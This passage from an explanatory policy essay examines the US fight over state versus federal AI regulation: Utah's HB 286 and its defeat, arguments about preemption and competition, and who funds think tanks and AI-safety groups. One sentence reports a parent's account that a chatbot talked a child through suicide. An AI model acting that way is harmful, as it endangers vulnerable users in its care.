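### Utah tries to act before Congress

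State legislators object that waiting for Congress could mean having no rules at all. *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off at the Knees*, an essay on the New York State Senate's website, accuses Frazier and his co-author Adam Thierer of offering a "false choice" between one federal law and a patchwork of state laws. It argues that the real alternative to state law is "essentially zero enduring federal AI law." After Congress's second attempt at preemption, Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) made the same point in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, asking why Congress would hamstring the states when they were the only ones evidently able to act.

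Chilson agrees that Congress should act, and said in the radio interview that setting a national standard is "Congress's job." He expected lawmakers to keep trying after their two failures in 2025. He did not say what should protect people from catastrophic risks in the meantime, beyond the existing law he relies on elsewhere.

Utah tested how much room a state would have. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who used to work at Google, introduced HB 286 in January 2026. The bill applied to developers that had trained a model with at least 10^26 computing operations and that had annual revenue of at least $500 million. They would have had to do the following:

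- Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it.
- Publish and follow a child-protection plan if they ran a chatbot that minors were likely to use and that had at least a million monthly users.
- Publish summaries of their risk assessments before releasing a new model.
- Report safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to public-safety authorities within 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger.

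The attorney general could seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The bill also protected whistleblowers.

Fiefia's case rested mainly on children. He had met parents whose children had become deeply attached to chatbots. He had also met one whose child, he said, had been talked through suicide by a chatbot. "We cannot wait for the next tragedy to act," he told Deseret News (2026). A House committee backed the bill unanimously, according to the Daily Herald's *Utah bill requires AI companies to share safety plans*.

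Frazier, by then a senior fellow at the Abundance Institute, criticized HB 286 and a second Fiefia bill, which would have restricted what chatbots could say to minors. He told Deseret News that AI companies already respond quickly to market pressure and that the bills treated AI as the cause of much deeper mental-health problems. He said lawmakers should not design rules around "speculative fears" and "the experience of a handful of unrepresentative users." He also thought the bills could raise First Amendment problems by controlling what information people can get from AI.

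These objections do not apply equally to the two bills. The First Amendment concern applies mostly to the chatbot bill, since HB 286 did not tell companies what their models could say. It is fair to call a disaster that kills 50 people "speculative", but not a child's suicide, though it may be hard to show how far a chatbot caused it. A rule aimed at rare but severe harm will nearly always draw on unrepresentative cases. Frazier speaks only for himself, and Chilson does not appear to have taken a public position on HB 286, though he has praised Utah's earlier AI law.

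Kirk Cullimore, the Republican majority leader of the state senate, raised a doubt closer to Chilson's own reasoning. He supported acting on what chatbots do to consumers but worried that HB 286 would influence how companies built future models. He said Utah's position had always been to keep a "super light touch" on AI development.

The White House then opposed the bill in a one-sentence memo to Cullimore, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), dated February 12. The memo calls the bill "unfixable" and gives no reason except that it "goes against the Administration's AI Agenda." A source told Axios for *Scoop: White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill* that officials also urged Fiefia several times to drop the bill and offered no changes that would satisfy them.

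The newsletter Model Republic points out in *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for* that the administration had said it would spare state child-safety laws. The newsletter favors the bill, but the memo did contradict what the administration had said, because it rejected the child-protection plans along with the rest of the bill.

HB 286 died when the session closed on March 6. KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm* blames the White House, whose pressure clearly mattered. But Cullimore had expressed his doubts three weeks before the memo, and a separate chatbot-safety bill passed the house 68 to 1 but fell three votes short in the senate. Public opinion was probably not the obstacle. In a January poll, more than 90% of Utah voters supported every part of HB 286, although two groups that favor AI-safety laws had commissioned the poll. Fiefia said he would keep refining the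 approach.

### When one state's experiment reaches everyone

Supporters of state laws often describe states as places to experiment. Chilson accepts this only if the experiment stays inside the state. "Once the fumes escape the hood, it's no longer an experiment," he told Nicastro (2025), in *Strangling AI, One State at a Time*. In the radio interview, he cited a California law on political advertising. Companies want to sell in such a large market, so people in Oklahoma and Iowa would probably end up with a system built to California's rules.

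This is a good argument about frontier developers in particular, since they are unlikely to train a separate model for each state. It also weakens the case for letting states experiment, because if every developer follows California's rule nationwide, nobody can compare California with a state that lacks the rule. Laws on how people use AI, which Lichfield would have left to the states, are easier to confine to one state and easier to compare.

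But how much one state's rule affects other states depends on what it requires. If California makes a company publish a safety plan, people in Oklahoma can read it, and their chatbot works as it did before. A requirement to change the model itself would affect them much more. Chilson's worry about imposing one state's values on the others therefore applies more strongly to his advertising example than to SB 53.

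The patchwork has also been slower to appear than critics feared. Salib wrote in June 2025 that other states might copy a good safety law, since that would be much easier than writing incompatible ones, though he allowed that state laws could eventually become a problem. Since then, politicians in several states have modeled their proposals on SB 53. In December 2025, New York Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the text of the RAISE Act with language nearly identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). HB 286 also followed SB 53 closely, and The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* reports similar bills in Michigan, Massachusetts and Illinois.

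States that copy California's SB 53 can still end up with different rules. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* explains that the RAISE Act as signed created an office, funded by fees on developers, that can issue its own rules. Those rules could diverge from California's over time. Utah would have added the child-protection plans. And the more closely other states follow SB 53, the more California sets the national standard, which Chilson says he doesn't want. His complaint that state laws conflict therefore gets weaker as his complaint that one state dominates gets stronger, and vice versa.

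History partly supports him. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, found that Congress has preempted state laws on new technologies partly to stop outlier states from imposing their preferences on the country, but that it usually puts a federal rule in their place. The 2025 moratorium would have broken that pattern. California's SB 53 lets the state accept a federal law in place of its own incident-reporting rules, and HB 286 had a similar provision.

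Salib's last argument is that Congress can later override bad or conflicting state laws, but no one can reverse a disaster that kills thousands of people. Bullock's warning that premature rules are hard to undo counts against this, but the record since then is mixed. New York narrowed the RAISE Act before it became law, and Colorado replaced its 2024 act before it took effect, though businesses there spent two years preparing for rules that never applied.

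## Does Chilson speak for the AI industry?

Chilson works for a nonprofit, but AI companies would welcome much of what he proposes. Many supporters of state AI laws call preemption a favor to the industry, and some critics point to the money behind his employers. These criticisms can mean three different things, and each needs different evidence:

- His policy benefits AI companies. The text of a proposal and its likely effects can show this.
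- Donors to his employers have an interest in the policy. To show this, a critic needs grant records and some knowledge of the donors' investments.
- Those donors determine what he says. This would take something like an instruction from a donor, a grant that required certain conclusions, or a change in his views that followed a change in his funding.

### What companies would gain

When House leaders revived preemption in November 2025, the charge that it would benefit Big Tech returned. The Tech Oversight Project's *Zombie AI Preemption Resurrects Despite Near-Universal Opposition* (2025) quotes the group's executive director, Sacha Haworth, calling the plan a "Big Tech handout" and a "get-out-of-jail-free card." She did not name Chilson.

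The second phrase has the same flaw as the Demand Progress coalition's "total immunity," since federal law would still apply. But preemption would clearly save AI companies money and free them from some legal duties, and Chilson himself gives lower compliance costs as one of his main reasons for wanting it. The limit he proposed on developers' liability would also benefit any company that releases a general-purpose model, including the largest.

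He answers that small companies need this help more than large ones do. In his April 2025 testimony on competition, Chilson described a crowded market in which newcomers often surprise the leaders. One industry survey included 2,011 companies in 2024, of which 578 had not appeared the year before. Eleven developers had built models as good as OpenAI's GPT-4. Amazon's share of the cloud-computing market had slipped from 33% to 30%, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had built powerful models unusually efficiently. He acknowledged that Nvidia led in AI chips, but said that many rivals were trying to catch up.

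Chilson thinks the cost of complying with regulation could end this competition. He accused the Biden administration of trying to draw the biggest companies into a "soft standard-setting cabal" at the expense of smaller ones. On this account, he is defending the industry's challengers against its incumbents.

His figures show that many companies were competing in 2025. They are weaker evidence about who can build the most capable models, since most companies in such a broad survey do other kinds of work. They also don't show that regulation was the main threat to competition, because he did not compare it with other barriers, such as the cost of chips.

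### Laws that cover only the largest developers

An AI law that cost every company $5 million a year would take half the revenue of a startup that brings in $10 million, but only 0.05% of the revenue of a company that brings in $10 billion. Chilson describes this unfairness, and it is a good reason to worry about laws that treat all companies alike.

But Utah's HB 286 would have applied only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Under the same assumption, the startup would have paid nothing and the smallest company covered would have paid 1% of its revenue. The law would have put incumbents at a slight disadvantage against new competitors, the opposite of what Chilson predicts.

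How well Chilson's argument applies depends on the threshold. It applies better to the RAISE bill he opposed, because a new company with rich investors could pass the bill's $100 million training threshold before it had any customers. A threshold based on computing power has a similar problem, since smaller companies will reach it as computing gets cheaper. HB 286 avoided this by also requiring high revenue.

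Chilson did not discuss laws limited to the largest developers in his testimony, but his description of AI as a stack of technologies, in which a change to one layer affects the others, suggests a possible reply. A startup that sells a legal-research app may rent its model from a large developer, which could pass on the cost of regulation. The startup might instead use an open model, which anyone can download and adapt, but a large developer might stop releasing open models if the law made it risky.

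The harm to competition depends on the rule. Publishing a safety plan would cost a developer with thousands of customers very little per customer. Liability for other people's misuse could do more damage, because a developer can't monitor or withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. The competition argument therefore supports Chilson's position on liability better than his opposition to disclosure laws.

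### Divisions within the industry

Not all AI companies want what Chilson wants. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the 2025 moratorium, although it would have freed his company from state AI laws.

A follower of Stigler could reply that an established company has reasons to support rules that would burden its rivals. That may be true, but a critic can find a selfish motive for either position, since a company may oppose regulation to protect its profits or support it to keep out competitors. Which companies favor a rule is therefore weak evidence of whether the rule is good.

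*The AI Industry's Revealed Preference for a State Patchwork*, a Substack essay, also notes that the industry "isn't monolithic," but questions the companies' complaints about state law. It argues that if the patchwork were as harmful as many companies say, they would accept serious federal rules in exchange for preemption. Instead, industry advocates began with the 2025 moratorium, which offered no such rules. Prominent supporters of a national standard then attacked California's SB 53, although some AI optimists thought it could be a model for federal law.

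The essay does not name Chilson, but its argument about bargaining applies to him too. In 2025 he asked for preemption, a safe harbor and limits on liability, all of which would further protect developers, and offered little in exchange. A company that wanted as little regulation as possible would ask for the same things, but so would someone who sincerely believed that regulation does more harm than good.

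The essay also notes that investors put $211 billion into American AI startups in 2025, 85% more than the year before. This makes it hard to believe that state laws were seriously harming the industry. But a national total can't show whether those laws discouraged particular small companies, and Colorado's broad AI act had not yet taken effect.

### Who has funded his employers

Chilson has worked for organizations that give grants and for ones that depend on donations. According to a biography on a Stand Together event page, he "led tech policy and related grant-making" at the network Charles Koch founded, so he helped direct its money to other groups working on technology policy. A list of the grants he handled is not easy to find.

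Chilson's next employer, the Center for Growth and Opportunity, began with a joint donation from the Charles Koch Foundation and the Huntsman Foundation, according to *The Abundance Agenda*, an American Prospect article by the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that investigates corporate influence. Tax data in ProPublica's *Center For Growth And Opportunity* show that contributions made up at least 99% of the center's revenue every year from 2017 to 2024, but do not include the donors' names. The center paid Chilson $82,250 in 2024, the year he moved to the Abundance Institute.

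Much less is known about who pays for the Abundance Institute. It was founded in 2024, and The American Prospect reported that almost all its staff came from the center. The center's revenue fell from $7.2 million in 2023 to about $228,000 in 2024. Siviq, a website that collects nonprofit filings, lists revenue of $7.1 million from the institute's 2024 filing. Donors may have followed the staff, but the similar revenue figures don't prove that they did.

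The institute has a link to the Koch network through Derek Johnson. Stand Together Trust's *Form 990* (2025), its tax filing for 2024, lists Johnson as the trust's principal officer. The Abundance Institute's LinkedIn page lists him among its people, but his role there is unclear. A man of the same name chaired the center's board from 2018 through 2023.

Stand Together Trust received $63 million from the Charles Koch Charitable Fund in 2024 and gave away about $132 million. Its grants included $280,000 to the technology-policy group TechFreedom and about $216,000 to the R Street Institute, which published the letter against the RAISE Act that Chilson signed. No grant from the trust to the Abundance Institute has come to light, although one may exist. No record of an AI company funding the institute is readily available either.

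LittleSis, a database of connections among powerful people and organizations, calls the institute a "Koch-backed" think tank in its profile of Chilson. It is the only easily found source that names Chilson when criticizing his funding. The public record supports the "Koch-backed" label better for his earlier employers than for the institute.

### Whether those donors have a stake in AI

DeSmog, a news site that covers the fossil-fuel industry, reported on Koch's commercial interest in AI in its December 2025 article *The Koch Network Is Pushing Trump to Accelerate AI, Documents Show*. His company, Koch, Inc., partnered with the software provider C3 AI in 2020 to improve its operations, and its real-estate arm has started building data centers. Data centers need a lot of electricity, so their growth could also help Koch's natural-gas business.

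In March 2025, Americans for Prosperity, a political group Koch created, asked the Trump administration to remove obstacles to powering data centers. It complained that more than 800 state proposals to regulate AI were "couched in fear." Chilson and Smith submitted their own comments for the same AI plan that month. DeSmog names neither Chilson nor his institute, and two groups can oppose the same state bills without coordinating.

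The report makes a good case that Koch's companies could profit from faster AI growth, but it is less convincing about preemption. A company that builds data centers cares a great deal about permits and power lines, but a state law on hiring software would affect it only indirectly.

Stand Together Trust has a more direct interest in AI. In 2024 it put $4.5 million into an investment fund called Trust Ventures AI Fund, and it owned nearly all of the fund. Its share was worth $6.3 million at the end of the year, or about 2% of the trust's assets. That is a small stake for an organization that gave away more than 20 times as much in grants that year.

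### The institute and the book "Abundance"

The Revolving Door Project mainly criticizes a wider movement that also uses the word "abundance." In a 2024 article in The American Prospect, it argued that many of the movement's groups have financial ties to AI, cryptocurrency, large technology companies or oil, and that careless deregulation could leave the next generation with new problems. The article names the institute but not Chilson.

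Many Americans know the word "abundance" from *Abundance*, the March 2025 book by the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson. They argue that rules written in the 1970s to protect the environment now often hinder dense housing and clean energy. The Abundance Institute opened before the book and has a different emphasis. According to the University of Utah's *Abundance Institute brings optimistic view to U partnership*, the institute's model is the free and unregulated early World Wide Web, and it wants to recreate those conditions for AI and other new technologies.

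The abundance movement is broad, and *Varieties of Abundance* (Teles, 2025) sorts it into six types, from "Red Plenty" to "Dark Abundance." Revolving Door Project's *Who is Behind the Growing Abundance Movement?* (2025) announced a longer report on the movement's funders, and the group's director said that wealthy people with an interest in deregulation had attached their "stale political agenda" to a newly popular idea. The announcement mentions neither Chilson nor the institute, and the criticism fits the institute poorly because the institute had chosen its name a year earlier.

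Shared sponsors are also weak evidence of a shared agenda. Stand Together and Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on AI safety, both helped sponsor the Abundance 2024 conference, where the institute's chief economist spoke.

### Whether donors determine what he says

There is no readily available evidence that donors direct Chilson's work, or of a direct reply from him to the criticism of his funding. In a footnote to his 2025 testimony, Chilson wrote that his views were his own and not necessarily the institute's. Witnesses often include such a disclaimer, and it does not address donors.

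Stand Together Trust's award letters forbid grantees from spending the money on lobbying or politics, and may require a report on how they used it. Neither condition requires researchers to reach a particular conclusion about AI.

Recipients of Koch money also disagree about AI. The Reason Foundation, which Stand Together funds according to The American Prospect, praised SB 53. That praise would be hard to explain if the network required its grantees to oppose state AI laws.

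But donors can also affect a debate by finding people who already agree with them and paying for their research, travel and publicity. Chilson could believe every word of his testimony and still reach more people because donors like his conclusions. This concern is more plausible than the idea that he says what he is told, though it would apply to almost any think tank.

### The same charge against safety groups

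Supporters of light-touch regulation make similar accusations about their opponents. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) examined two groups that promote AI-safety laws in Republican states, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project. In 2023, Encode's founder said its main funders were the philanthropies of the liberal billionaire Pierre Omidyar. The Secure AI Project does not disclose its donors, and its leader spent seven years at Open Philanthropy. The two groups spent nearly $50,000 in total on lobbying in Nebraska between January and mid-March 2026.

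Encode also gave $10,000 to Utah legislator Doug Fiefia's campaign days before he introduced an AI-safety bill that both groups supported. The timing looks bad, though groups often give money to politicians who already agree with them. Encode told the newspaper that it was nonpartisan and worked with both parties, and the Secure AI Project replied similarly. The article also acknowledged that many tech interests had "generously supported" President Trump, who opposes state AI regulation.

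An earlier Politico report, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, found that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The report warned that the fellows' focus on an AI apocalypse could crowd out other concerns and benefit leading AI companies with ties to the network. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. According to The Next Web, the organization's early sympathy for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, had made it a target.

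Chilson did not make either accusation, and any comments by him on who funds safety groups are hard to find. The closest is the title of his 2024 Reason article on the Center for AI Policy's bill. The title links the bill to effective altruism but doesn't name a donor.
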